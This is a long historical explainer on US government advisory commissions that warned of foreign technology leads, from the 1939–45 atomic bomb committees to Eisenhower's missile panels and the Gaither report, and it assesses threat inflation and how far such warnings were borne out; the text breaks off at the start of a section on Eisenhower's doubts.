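# Government advisory commissions and technology rivalry, from the Cold War missile panels to the call for a Manhattan Project for AI

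## What advisory commissions are and how to judge their warnings

An advisory commission is a panel that studies a question for a government and recommends action but cannot order it. Its members usually include people from outside government, such as scientists, retired officers, executives and former officials. In the United States, presidents and members of Congress have repeatedly turned to such panels when they feared that another country was pulling ahead in a technology, from German atomic research in 1939 to Chinese artificial intelligence in the 2020s. Several panels concluded that the rival was close or already ahead and that the country should mobilize, which in practice means money, priority, new laws or new agencies. Some of those warnings were right and others were badly wrong, but even some of the wrong ones led to a great deal of spending.

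### Who creates a commission

Presidents create commissions by executive order, Congress creates them by statute, and federal agencies create them on their own authority. Most panels that advise the executive branch come under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which Congress passed in 1972 because it was concerned that committees were multiplying and that the public could not see what they did. Under the act, now part of the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* title, the function of these committees "should be advisory only", and the responsible official decides.

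Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, counted 1,021 federal advisory committees in fiscal year 2023. Statutes required 58% of these and presidential directives only 3%. Most have nothing to do with foreign rivals (one advises on grain inspection, another on the Black Hills National Forest). The act requires "fairly balanced" membership but doesn't specify how members are chosen, so the head of the agency picks them unless a statute or order names someone else. This makes independent advice harder to get, because the official who will receive the report also chooses its writers. The act also exempts any committee that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) sets up or uses, which matters for panels that question intelligence assessments.

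A presidential panel works for the president. The White House sets the question, selects the members and is typically the only recipient of the report. Presidents can act quickly on the panel's advice if they agree with it, or shelve the report if they don't.

Congress has less control over any single panel, because its leaders share the appointments. No law defines a congressional commission. *Congressional Commissions* (2026), a reference document from the Congressional Research Service, which does research for lawmakers, uses a working definition. Under it, a congressional commission is a temporary body that Congress establishes in an advisory or commemorative role, that has at least some members appointed by members of Congress, and that reports to Congress. By that definition, Congress created 174 commissions between 1989 and the end of 2025.

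That number is approximate, because deciding what counts takes judgement and a search can miss commissions created deep inside long omnibus laws. The total also includes bodies that planned anniversaries, such as the Benjamin Franklin Tercentenary Commission. The list includes the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States (1996) and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (2018). It omits the Hart-Rudman national security panel because the executive branch created it.

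How the parties divide a commission's seats seems to matter. Wright introduced a comparison of six congressional commissions for the online journal Just Security, including the commission on the September 11 attacks and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission of 2009. The September 11 commission had five seats for each party and adopted its report unanimously. On the financial crisis commission, Democrats appointed six members and Republicans four, and all four Republican appointees voted against the report. Two cases cannot show that the seating caused the different outcomes, and the causes of a financial crisis were probably a more partisan subject than the attacks.

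Commissions can also have trouble getting access to secrets. The September 11 commission had the power to subpoena witnesses and records, but it still had to bargain with the White House over the president's daily intelligence briefs. A team of four eventually read them and briefed the other commissioners. A panel on a foreign missile program is in much the same position, and its estimate can only be as good as the material the agencies hand over.

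A standing commission has no end date. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000, publishes a report every year. The Congressional Research Service includes only temporary bodies in its count of 174, so it leaves this one out. Reporting annually lets the members revise the previous year's claims, which a one-time commission cannot do, but it also gives them an incentive to find something to report each year.

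All of these bodies have to persuade, and they do it with expertise, well-known names, publicity and, when the membership is bipartisan, some protection from accusations of partisanship. Critics have long complained that legislators appoint commissions to avoid blame for hard decisions and then ignore the results. Congress can give a panel more force, as it did for military base closures, when it agreed in advance that a commission's list would take effect unless lawmakers passed a resolution rejecting the whole list. Commissions on foreign technology have to win votes for each recommendation separately.

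Advisory commissions also depend on the continued support of the officials they advise. In NPR's *Trump cuts to science advisory boards have long-lasting consequences, researchers say* (2026), Katia Riddle described a federal committee on long COVID that received its termination notice before its first meeting. It was one of more than 100 science-focused committees that the second Trump administration had ended, according to the journal *Nature*. An executive order cannot abolish a committee that a statute requires, so Congress has a reason to establish a panel by law if it wants the panel's warning to survive a change in White House priorities.

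### Capability, intention and deadline

A threat claim is a commission's statement about what a rival has, what the rival is trying to do, or when the rival will be ahead. Reports tend to mix these three kinds of claim, but separating them helps because different evidence is relevant to each.

Claims about capability concern things that exist, such as missiles in silos, chips coming off a production line or a computer program that passes a given test. Someone can in principle count them. Photographs, signals from test flights, purchased or captured hardware and, decades later, the rival's own archives can confirm such a claim, or refute it by showing a far lower count. But missing evidence can mislead. If no aircraft has photographed a region, the lack of missiles in the photographs is only weak evidence that the region has none.

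A rival's intentions are harder to establish. The best evidence is orders, minutes, budgets and the testimony of people who were present, but most of it emerges long after it could have informed a decision, if at all. A rival's conduct is evidence of its aims only if it would have acted differently with other aims. For example, a government may mass an army on a border because it plans to attack or because it fears an attack. Published plans are some evidence, but governments announce many goals that they never fund.

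A warning's deadline should be the easiest part to check. When it can't be checked, the usual reason is that nobody defined "ahead". A forecast that "the rival will have 300 missiles in two years" can be proved wrong. It is almost impossible to disprove that "the rival could overtake us within the decade unless we act", because "could" allows any outcome and "unless we act" lets the commission credit the country's response if the rival doesn't overtake it.

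### Being heeded and being right

Uptake is the extent to which a commission's recommendations become law, budgets or executive action. Vindication is later evidence that its threat claim was right as stated, including the dates it gave. Either can occur without the other.

| | Later evidence confirmed the claim | Later evidence refuted the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Government acted** | The country prepared for a real danger | Money and laws went to a danger that was smaller or later than claimed, or absent |
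| **Government did not act** | A real danger arrived after a warning that nobody used | A false alarm that cost little |

The missile gap, a nonexistent Soviet lead in long-range missiles that many Americans feared in the late 1950s, belongs in the top right. A panel whose warning belongs in the top left was right about the rival, but it may still have recommended something useless.

Press coverage and new laws on a commission's subject are both poor signs of uptake. In the comparison that Wright introduced, the media widely praised the Moynihan Commission on government secrecy, but Congress and the White House largely ignored it. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank financial reform in 2010, before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission published its report in 2011, so counting new laws on the commission's subject would wrongly credit the report with that one. Even when a law follows a report,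 lawmakers may have already wanted it.

A deeper difficulty in judging a warning by later events is that the warning can change them. Suppose a commission reports that the rival has 100 missiles and builds 100 a year, while the United States has 200 and builds 50. At those rates the two arsenals are level at 300 after two years, and from then on the rival leads. Alarmed, Congress raises American production to 120 a year, and the rival never catches up. The failed forecast does not by itself show that the commission was wrong, because the forecast assumed that production rates would stay the same, and the commission's purpose was to prompt a change.

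Suppose next that the rival notices the American buildup, feels threatened and doubles its own output to 200 a year. The arsenals are now level at 350 after fifteen months, nine months sooner than the commission had said. The warning seems more than vindicated, but the response to it brought the date forward. Scholars of international relations call this spiral the security dilemma, in which measures one state takes to protect itself make another less secure, and the second state arms in reply.

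When a government reacts to a commission's warning and the predicted disaster doesn't happen by the deadline, we can't tell whether the forecast was wrong or the reaction prevented the disaster. But archives may show whether the commission was right about conditions before anyone reacted, such as whether the rival had 100 missiles or was already planning to expand. It is fair to judge the commission on those claims and leave the forecast unresolved. That is unsatisfying, but better than giving the commission credit for every disaster that didn't happen.

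### Threat inflation and securitization

A warning that proves wrong can still be honest, because the charge of threat inflation concerns how well the evidence supported the claim when it was made. *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (Kaufmann, 2004) lists four marks of inflation, any one of which is enough: the claim goes beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible; it rests on worst-case assumptions about a series of largely unrelated questions; it depends on holding reassuring intelligence to a stricter standard than alarming intelligence; or its reasoning is circular.

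The second mark relies on probability. If an honest analyst is as likely to land above the middle estimate as below it, landing above it on five unrelated questions in a row should happen about once in 32 tries. The fourth mark concerns arguments that confuse capability with intention. Kaufmann's example is the Bush administration's argument for invading Iraq in 2003, in which officials cited Saddam Hussein's hostile aims as evidence that he had banned weapons, and the weapons as evidence of his aims. Neither claim had independent support.

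Kaufmann gives five reasons why it worked. Leaders could reframe the issue from containing a regional aggressor to stopping an attack on America. They controlled which intelligence the public saw. The presidency carries authority on foreign affairs that critics cannot match. The press, independent experts and the opposition party failed to push back. And the September 11 attacks had put the country in a crisis mood. Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a shock like this, which makes policymakers ready to act.

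An advisory commission has no control over intelligence and none of the presidency's authority, so the parallel is loose. But Kaufmann reports that a book by Kenneth Pollack, an outside analyst, persuaded many moderates who distrusted the White House, and that at least ten members of Congress cited Pollack when they explained their support for the war. A commission's influence also rests on its credibility as an outsider, which lends as much weight to a bad claim as to a good one.

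Scholars disagree about why threats get exaggerated. Trevor Thrall and the other contributors to an edited volume on the subject compare four explanations: realism (roughly, that states react to shifts in power), domestic politics, psychology, and constructivism, which holds that societies build their ideas of danger through talk and shared belief. A chapter from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, favors the domestic explanation. It argues that an expansive foreign policy concentrates its benefits on a few groups, giving them a strong reason to exaggerate threats, and spreads its costs so thinly that hardly anyone organizes against it.

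*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, sets out the constructivist idea of securitization. As Floyd explains their theory in *Security and the Environment*, an issue becomes a security issue when a powerful speaker presents it as a matter of survival and the relevant audience accepts that. Acceptance takes the issue out of ordinary politics and makes exceptional measures seem justified. On this account, a commission's report is an attempt to securitize an issue, and Congress is the audience that accepts the attempt or doesn't.

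The three scholars decline "to decide whether it is really a threat". Their theory can therefore help explain why a warning is taken up, but not whether it is vindicated. They also think securitization is usually harmful, because it shuts down democratic debate and feeds the security dilemma, though they grant that a state facing a determined aggressor may have no choice.

Floyd is less willing to condemn it in every case. She asks who benefits. Officials may follow the alarm with measures that protect the people they said were in danger, or those measures may never come while the officials gain a new mission or keep their funding. She puts the Clinton administration's talk of "environmental security" in the latter group. Her question is a good one to ask about any commission whose members work in the industry that would receive the money, though a person who stands to gain from a warning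 may still be correct.

### The Soviet bomb of 1949

Experts can also underestimate a rival's progress. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949, and American aircraft picked up the fallout within days. On September 20, while scientists were already studying the samples, CIA analysts still estimated that the first Soviet bomb would most probably come in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest. President Truman announced the test three days later.

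The analysts were right that Stalin wanted the bomb, which nobody seriously doubted, but they underestimated how far the Soviet program had got, and their most probable date was off by almost four years. An intelligence agency made this mistake, not a commission, but it shows a weakness in the first of Kaufmann's marks. That test compares a warning with the judgement of disinterested experts, and in this case their judgement was wrong. If a panel had warned in 1948 of a Soviet bomb within a year, its estimate would have been well outside the official range, and a careful reader might have called it inflated. At the end of January 1950, four months after telling the public about the Soviet test, Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead.

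## The committees behind the atomic bomb, 1939 to 1945

Ten years before the Soviet test, American physicists were worried about Germany. Chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom in December 1938, and several physicists who had fled Europe feared that Hitler's scientists would use the discovery to build a bomb. One of these refugees, Leo Szilard, helped write a letter of warning that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939. Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew President Franklin Roosevelt, needed more than two months to get a meeting and deliver it. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Roosevelt understood that Sachs wanted to make sure "the Nazis don't blow us up" and told an aide to act.

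### The Uranium Committee

Lyman Briggs, director of the National Bureau of Standards, chaired the small committee that followed, and its other members were one ordnance officer each from the Army and the Navy. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's own account of the project, Szilard and two fellow refugees, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, attended the first meeting on October 21, 1939, as guests. The committee soon recommended that the government buy four tons of graphite and fifty tons of uranium oxide to test whether uranium could sustain a chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others. *The Manhattan Project*, an Energy Department history, reports that the first money, $6,000, came in February 1940.

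The committee gained some momentum in April 1940 from news that the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin had begun a large uranium program. But the Americans were working mostly on a reactor to produce power, and nobody had given the president a good reason to think that a bomb would be small enough to drop.

By the spring of 1941, Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the government's defense research, was in charge of the program and wanted outsiders to judge whether it deserved more money. The National Academy of Sciences, which advises the government, appointed a committee under the physicist Arthur Compton. Its *Report of the Uranium Committee*, dated May 17, 1941, recommended six months of much more intensive work, because "we must not risk giving an enemy nation the advantage". The committee thought aircraft might scatter radioactive material over enemy territory from 1943, and that bombs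 were unlikely before 1945.

They also wrongly imagined a bomb that ran on slow neutrons. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) calls this a strange oversight, since Americans had attended British meetings where scientists discussed using fast neutrons. Reactors slow neutrons down because slow neutrons are more likely to split another atom, but slowing them takes time, and a bomb blows itself apart before slow neutrons can do much. Compton's second report, on July 11, mentioned fast neutrons only in connection with plutonium, a new element that forms inside reactors. Bush found that report disappointing too.

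### The MAUD report

A few days later Bush received a draft from London that changed the outlook. In the spring of 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, had worked out that fast neutrons would make almost pure uranium-235 explode. This rare form of the metal makes up about one part in 140 of natural uranium. They greatly underestimated the amount needed, but their physics was right, and the British government set up a committee code-named MAUD to pursue the idea.

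The MAUD Committee (1941) wrote that its members had begun "with more skepticism than belief". It explained that a piece of uranium-235 below a critical size is safe and a larger piece explodes, so a bomb could consist of two safe halves that a gun fires together. The committee estimated that 25 pounds of uranium-235 would do as much damage as 1,800 tons of TNT. A plant costing about £5 million could separate enough for three bombs a month by passing uranium gas through very fine gauze. The chemical company ICI thought the material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943.

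No one could test the principle on a small scale, because anything below the critical size will not explode. A government had to rely on the calculations or drop the idea. The date helped it choose, because the committee warned that any considerable delay would postpone the weapon by the same amount.

The committee had much less information about Germany. It knew that the Germans had gone to great trouble to secure heavy water, a rare form of water that is useful in reactors, but it thought heavy water had little immediate value for the war. It also argued that the British line of work would probably occur to "any capable physicist". The committee was guessing at Germany's capability from Britain's own, with no evidence that any German had done the calculation.

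### Compton's third report and Roosevelt's decision

Bush took the British MAUD findings to Roosevelt on October 9, 1941, without waiting for Compton to check them, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. Roosevelt told him to move as fast as he could and find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, but not to start production without further approval.

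Compton's committee, now larger, reported on November 6 (National Academy of Sciences, 1941). The size of the bomb depended on how big a target a uranium-235 nucleus presents to a fast neutron. If the target is small, a neutron travels farther before it splits a nucleus, so the sphere of uranium must be larger to catch it. Nobody had enough pure uranium-235 to measure this, so the committee worked out two cases from experiments on ordinary uranium. In the more likely case, a bare sphere with a radius of 7 centimeters, weighing 26 kilograms, would be just critical. In the other, the sphere would weigh 720 kilograms. A thick shell that scattered escaping neutrons back would halve the radius and so cut the weight to an eighth, or roughly 3 and 90 kilograms. The committee therefore gave a range of 2 to 100 kilograms.

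The committee next considered how much of the uranium would split before the heat pushed the metal apart. A British calculation gave 3.5% for one design, Compton calculated 1.4% for a bare sphere, and Enrico Fermi roughly estimated 1%. Robert Oppenheimer's estimate was about ten times higher, and the committee included it in the report with a remark that he had probably neglected some factor. The committee also admitted that its estimate of the bomb's destructiveness was a tenth of a British physicist's, and that it hadn't seen the physicist's calculation. Anyone with the training could redo these calculations, and several people on both sides of the Atlantic had already done so.

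The committee expected bombs "within three or four years" if the country made every possible effort. It guessed that the separation plant would cost $50 million to $100 million and the rest about $30 million.

A definite calculation changed the mind of James Conant, Bush's deputy, who had wanted to shelve uranium work until the war was over. In September 1941 scientists described an actual weapon to him. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History (2014) quotes his reply: "If such a weapon is going to be made, we must do it first." The physics convinced him that a bomb was possible, and the work seemed urgent because Germany might build one first.

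Bush sent the third report to Roosevelt on November 27. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor ten days later, and on January 19, 1942, the president returned the report with a note that began "OK" and advised Bush to keep it in his own safe. By then Bush had put people in charge of the main lines of work. Roosevelt approved full production in June, and the Army took over construction that summer. On paper, the government followed the Academy's advice very closely, but the British committee had done much of the persuading, and the war was also part of the reason.

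The estimates from both committees can be set against the outcome:

| | MAUD Committee, July 1941 | Compton's committee, November 1941 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 for one bomb | 25 pounds (11 kg) | 2 to 100 kg | About 70 kg, the whole output by mid-August 1945, was enough for one |
| Damage, in tons of TNT | 1,800 | About 30 per kg of uranium | About 15,000 at Hiroshima |
| First bombs | End of 1943 | Late 1944 to late 1945 | July and August 1945 |
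| Separation plant | £5 million | $50 million to $100 million | About $1.2 billion for the Oak Ridge complex |

The claim that a bomb was feasible was correct, and so was Compton's date. Both committees were badly wrong about cost, and both underestimated the explosion. Their errors were not all in the same direction, which counts in their favor.

### What the advisers knew about Germany

The main text of Compton's third report mentions Germany only as a target, in an estimate of how much uranium it would take to destroy its military and industrial sites. On March 9, 1942, Bush wrote to Roosevelt that the country might be in a race, but that he had "no indication of the status of the enemy program" and had taken no definite steps to find out.

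Nine months later Bush wrote that Germany might be six months or a year ahead, but he added that there was almost no real information and that such comparisons were "nearly pure speculation". He gave this estimate in his *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942), which went to the vice president, the secretary of war and the Army chief of staff.

Germany had already decided not to race. Its Army Ordnance Office ran the uranium research, and in December 1941, with the invasion of Russia in trouble, an order went out to stop any research that would not produce results in time for the war. A report to the office, probably by project scientists, recommended building up to an industrial scale anyway. The Army refused and handed the work back to a civilian research council in early 1942. Heisenberg, Germany's leading nuclear physicist, later traced the decision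 to a meeting with the armaments minister, Albert Speer, in June 1942. Walker's *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb* shows that the Army had settled the matter more than half a year earlier. Roosevelt's "OK" therefore came within weeks of the German decision not to proceed.

Historians still argue over how to describe Germany's wartime nuclear research. Walker calls it a weapons program that stayed in the laboratory because the Army had more pressing needs. Popp and colleagues argue that a bomb program never began, since no one in Germany produced anything like the Frisch–Peierls calculation. They put the research's total wartime budget at about 10 million marks, or $4 million at the 1940 exchange rate. The disagreement is mostly about what the scientists were trying to do. Neither side thinks Germany attempted the industrial effort the Americans feared.

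The fear had some basis in 1940, however. Popp and colleagues conclude that a uranium bomb was beyond wartime Germany, but that an aggressive program starting by about the middle of 1940 might, with a great deal of luck, have yielded a few plutonium bombs. Germany and the United States were roughly level in reactor experiments until mid-1942. Bush's claim that Germany was a year ahead was already wrong when he made it, two weeks after Fermi's team in Chicago had run the first self-sustaining chain reaction.

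The advisers relied on a worst case, which is one of Kaufmann's marks of threat inflation. They assumed that German physicists had made the same calculation and that their government had then backed it. But Bush told the people who had to decide that this was a guess, and it is hard to call that dishonest.

A better complaint is that the Americans probably never studied German journals systematically. These journals published some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many by the people a bomb program would have needed. In Britain, Peierls went through them for the first few years of the war and concluded that Germany had no crash program. The journals alone could not have settled the question, though, because open publication could have been a deception, as Oppenheimer warned about one German paper in March 1944.

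### What Alsos found

General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who ran the American project, sent a unit code-named Alsos to find out how close Germany was to an atomic bomb. The unit followed the Allied armies through Europe, with the physicist Samuel Goudsmit as its scientific head. In November 1944, Goudsmit and a colleague read captured papers in Strasbourg. HistoryNet quotes his conclusion that Germany had no atomic bomb and "was not likely to have one in any reasonable time". The Germans had not begun to separate uranium-235.

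The mission later seized laboratories, scientists and about 400 secret reports, but found no trace of even a preliminary stage of bomb development. Heisenberg's last reactor experiment, in the spring of 1945, used about 1,400 kilograms of heavy water, compared with the 6,300 kilograms needed for the first American heavy-water reactor.

More evidence came from ten of the German scientists, whom the British held at a country house, Farm Hall, and secretly recorded. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013) includes excerpts in which the scientists react to the news of Hiroshima with disbelief, and Heisenberg suggests that "some dilettante in America" has bluffed the authorities. Goudsmit took such ignorance as proof that the Germans had never understood how a bomb worked. Walker thinks he went too far, while Popp and colleagues are closer to Goudsmit, but the claim of a German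 threat was wrong on either view.

### Why the project went on

By the time of the Strasbourg discovery, the Manhattan Project was enormous. People who invoke it, as advocates of a similar push for AI did in 2024, usually have its scale in mind. It cost about $2 billion, a little under 1% of what the United States spent on the war. Employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, according to Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013). That figure understates the effort because workers kept leaving. At Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, the construction force turned over at 20% a month. Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people, or one American in 250, had worked on the bomb by August 1945.

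The Army did all of its spending after the German Army had made its decision. Monthly figures from the official history, which Stan Norris posted in a comment on Wellerstein's article, begin in August 1942. They show that the Army spent about $529 million, nearly a quarter of the total through 1946, between December 1944 and August 1945, after Goudsmit had read the Strasbourg papers.

Popp and colleagues attribute this to momentum, since the project had become too big and costly to stop, and to the war with Japan. But from the beginning, advisers had also given reasons that didn't depend on Germany. The MAUD Committee wrote in 1941 that the effort would not be wasted if the war ended first, because no nation would want to be without such a weapon. Bush argued similarly in December 1942 that if other nations were going to have atomic power, and perhaps a new explosive with it, the United States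 had to as well. When advisers give several reasons for a program, it is harder to cancel if one of them no longer holds.

On April 23, 1945, Groves sent the secretary of war a memorandum on the project. *Atomic Fission Bombs* (1945) gives its purpose as building a weapon to win the war quickly, save American lives, and make the country safer afterward. Germany surrendered two weeks later, and the United States dropped the bombs on Japan in August. Szilard, who had done so much to start the project, opposed using them. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, Wellerstein argues that Szilard's position was consistent, because he had wanted a bomb to deter Hitler and the project had since changed into one that gave the government a bomb to use first.

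## Eisenhower's panels and the missile gap, 1954 to 1961

In 1945 the only way to deliver an atomic bomb was by airplane. Bombers take hours to cross an ocean, so the defender may see them coming and shoot some down. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which carries a nuclear warhead from one continent to another, takes about half an hour. In a 1954 policy paper later published by the State Department, the National Security Council acknowledged that it knew of no defense against such missiles. The council, the president's committee of senior officials on foreign and military policy, thought the Soviet Union might have working ICBMs by about 1963, or 1960 at the earliest.

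President Dwight Eisenhower gave several problems of this kind to panels of private citizens. Halperin (1961) wrote in *The Gaither Committee and the Policy Process* that the practice had begun under Truman and that the panels' tasks grew steadily more varied under Eisenhower. Some panels finished their work without the public ever hearing of them. The Gaither Committee became famous, and it is the panel most closely tied to the missile gap.

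### The Teapot committee and the Killian panel

In 1954 a committee of scientists code-named Teapot, under the mathematician John von Neumann, reviewed the Air Force's work on long-range missiles. A rocket that could carry an early atomic bomb across an ocean would have been enormous, and it would have had to land very close to its target. The hydrogen bomb eased both problems because it is far more powerful for its weight. A lighter warhead needs a smaller rocket, and a more powerful one can miss by a few miles and still destroy a city. The committee advised the Air Force to relax the accuracy it required of Atlas, its ICBM, and to speed up the project. The Air Force gave Atlas top priority.

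According to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957), Eisenhower later dated the real start of the missile program to 1954 and 1955, "when the light warhead came in sight". The Teapot committee's central claim, like that of Compton's committee in 1941, was about what American engineers could build, so the engineers could test it by building it.

James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), led the Technological Capabilities Panel, which reported in 1955. It studied the danger of surprise attack, and its intelligence group wanted a way to find out what the Soviet Union had. Robert Sprague, an electronics manufacturer who sat on the steering committee, recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Robert Sprague* (1986) that Edwin Land, the head of Polaroid,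 proposed an airplane that would fly at 70,000 feet, above the reach of Soviet missiles, with cameras sharp enough to show airfields and missile sites. An engineer at Lockheed already had a design, and Land thought Polaroid could make the photographic equipment. The committee approved enthusiastically. The plane was the U-2, which flew over the Soviet Union for four years.

Others have also received some of the credit for the plane. *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of the former State Department official Paul Nitze, reports that Nitze argued for overhead photography at a conference in the 1950s and that Richard Bissell, of the CIA, later said the argument had persuaded him. The plane could supply the kind of evidence about a rival that Bush had lacked in 1942.

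### A question about shelters

In April 1957 the National Security Council was considering a national program of fallout shelters, which protect people from radioactive dust after a nuclear explosion but not from the blast. It ordered several studies, including one by a new Security Resources Panel, chaired by H. Rowan Gaither, under the science advisers in the Office of Defense Mobilization. The Council wanted a broad opinion on the relative value of active defenses, such as interceptors and antiaircraft missiles, and passive ones, such as shelters.

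Gaither also chaired the board of RAND, a research organization that did much of its work for the Air Force. RAND analysts under Albert Wohlstetter had just examined how easily a surprise attack could destroy the bombers of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the force that would retaliate against the Soviet Union. As Sprague remembered it, Wohlstetter concluded that protecting the bombers would save far more people than shelters would, because nobody would attack if enough bombers could survive and strike back. Wohlstetter briefed Gaither, and the panel made the safety of the bombers its main subject.

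The panel had some warrant for doing so, because the Council had also asked it to look at the deterrent value of American retaliatory forces (Security Resources Panel, 1957). But the panel had started with shelters, and it ended up ranking them below bombers and missiles and calling its report "Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age". RAND also influenced the panel's work on shelters. Halperin notes that the civil defense section reflected the ideas of Herman Kahn, another RAND analyst, and that the panel's technical adviser also came from RAND.

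More than ninety people took part. Gaither fell ill in September, and Sprague took over as director, with William Foster of the Olin-Mathieson chemical company as co-director. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the panel lists the rest of the steering committee, which included the presidents of Williams College and the Brookings Institution, a management consultant, an electric utility executive, the MIT engineer Jerome Wiesner, and men from Bell Telephone Laboratories and Airborne Instruments Laboratories. A separate group of advisers included Robert Lovett and John McCloy, both prominent members of the foreign policy establishment, along with retired military officers and the president of CBS.

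Some of these men worked for companies that could expect defense contracts, so Floyd's question about who benefits is fair. Yet Lovett told the Council that the members had reached their conclusions against their inclination, and Halperin describes Sprague as reluctant to endorse any spending program. The members' prior convictions may have mattered more than money. Nitze, who worked on the panel's staff, had led the drafting of NSC 68, a 1950 paper that called for a large military buildup, and in 1954 he had already named 1958 and 1960 as especially dangerous years. *Eisenhower and the Gaither Report* (Snead, 1997) concludes that the panel's findings owed as much to its members' preconceptions as to the evidence they examined.

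The panel also decided early to review existing studies instead of attempting new inventions. That was sensible given that it had only a few months, but any error in the studies was likely to end up in the report.

### The danger years

The panel delivered its report to Eisenhower on November 7, 1957. It began with Soviet intentions and wrote that it had found no evidence to "refute the conclusion" that they were expansionist. This wording put the burden of proof on anyone who thought they were not. The panel then turned to Soviet capabilities, where it mostly assumed that the Soviet Union would build whatever it could.

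The panel estimated that the Soviet Union was spending about $40 billion a year on its armed forces and $17 billion on heavy industry. This was roughly what the United States spent on the same things, though the Soviet economy was only a little over one-third the size. The panel projected that Soviet military spending might reach double the American level in a decade if it kept growing as it had in the 1950s and American spending stayed flat. That would require Soviet military spending to grow about 7% a year.

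Another of the panel's projections seems inconsistent with its growth figures. The panel wrote that Soviet output was growing 1.5 times as fast as American output and would exceed half the American level by 1980 even if the Soviet growth rate halved in the meantime. The American growth rate of 3.5% a year assumed in an appendix implies a Soviet rate of 5.25%. If the Soviet rate fell steadily to half that by 1980, Soviet output would then be at most about two-fifths of American output.

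The panel judged that the Soviet Union had "probably surpassed us in ICBM development" and would probably have a significant force of ICBMs with megaton warheads by 1959. The United States probably wouldn't have such a force by then, or any means of early warning. Because SAC kept its planes and their bombs at a few dozen bases, missiles could destroy both before the crews took off. Soviet bombers could then attack a country that had little left to strike back with.

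An appendix divided the future into four periods. Until 1959 or early 1960, either side could almost disarm the other with a surprise attack, unless the side attacked had planes on alert. The "very critical period" for the United States would last from then until 1961 or 1962. After that, both sides would have many ICBMs. From the early 1970s, the panel expected an endless contest between better missiles and better defenses, and it thought this contest could be extremely unstable.

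The panel gave conflicting accounts of how much it knew about Soviet missiles. It wrote in its covering letter that it had drawn on information "of extreme scope and depth", but ten pages into the report it complained that the country had "too few solid facts" about Soviet capabilities and urged the government to collect more, even at some risk. The second statement seems nearer the truth. The panel took its estimates from the intelligence agencies and admitted that none of the specific numbers could be exact, though it insisted that the general picture was well established.

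The panel had one reassuring piece of evidence: the Soviet Union had recently built only a few long-range jet bombers. It inferred that Moscow was probably taking a calculated risk and moving much of its effort from bombers to missiles. The guess was reasonable, but it meant that the panel took evidence of a smaller threat than feared as a sign that the next threat would be larger. That comes close to the double standard for intelligence that Kaufmann counts as a mark of threat inflation. A writer for War Room, an Army War College publication, has also criticized the panel for concentrating on the worst imaginable case, a nuclear strike against the United States, and neglecting almost everything else.

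### What the panel wanted to buy

The panel gave the highest value to measures meant to protect and strengthen the forces that deterred an attack. It wanted perhaps 500 bombers ready to take off with weapons aboard within the warning time, which would shrink to between 7 and 22 minutes once missiles came into service. It also called for better radar and for spreading the planes over more airfields, with hardened shelters for many of them. It proposed raising the planned first force of ICBMs from 80 to 600 and that of intermediate-range missiles, which would have to be based overseas, from 60 to 240. It also proposed roughly tripling the planned fleet of six Polaris missile submarines.

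The second group of measures was for the population. It included stronger air defenses, a system to shoot down ICBMs, and fallout shelters for the whole country. Both groups would come on top of a defense budget of about $38 billion a year:

| Fiscal year | Deterrent forces ($ billion) | Protecting the population ($ billion) | Total ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 2.87 | 1.86 | 4.73 |
| 1960 | 4.56 | 4.38 | 8.94 |
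| 1961 | 5.04 | 6.88 | 11.92 |
| 1962 | 3.65 | 6.01 | 9.66 |
| 1963 | 2.97 | 6.00 | 8.97 |
| Five years | 19.09 | 25.13 | 44.22 |

At its peak in 1961 the program would have raised defense spending by nearly a third. The panel thought the country could afford it. Defense took 8.5% of national output in 1957, against 14% during the Korean War and 41% at the height of the Second World War. The panel conceded that the whole program would require higher taxes, a larger federal debt and cuts elsewhere, and would probably slow highway construction.

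The shelter figures are harder to follow. Congress's Joint Committee on Defense Production printed the full report, *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age*, in 1976, after it was declassified. An appendix puts the cost of fallout shelters for everyone at about $25 billion, almost as much as the table allows for shelters, air defense and missile defense together. Perhaps the panel expected part of the money to come from private owners or later budgets, since it said the shelters would need private investment.

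The panel estimated that in a medium-sized attack about half the population would be casualties without protection, and that fallout shelters would spare nearly half of those people. McCloy told Eisenhower that this came to something like $100 for each life possibly saved, but he seems to have quoted the cost of sheltering one person. The report's figures give $125 for each person sheltered ($25 billion for a future population of 200 million) and about $500 for each of the fifty million or so lives the shelters might save.

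### Eisenhower's doubts

Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, went into orbit on October 4, 1957, six months after the Council had asked for the study and a month before the panel reported. A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead a long way, so the launch drew attention to Soviet missiles and made the panel's alarming report on them especially timely.

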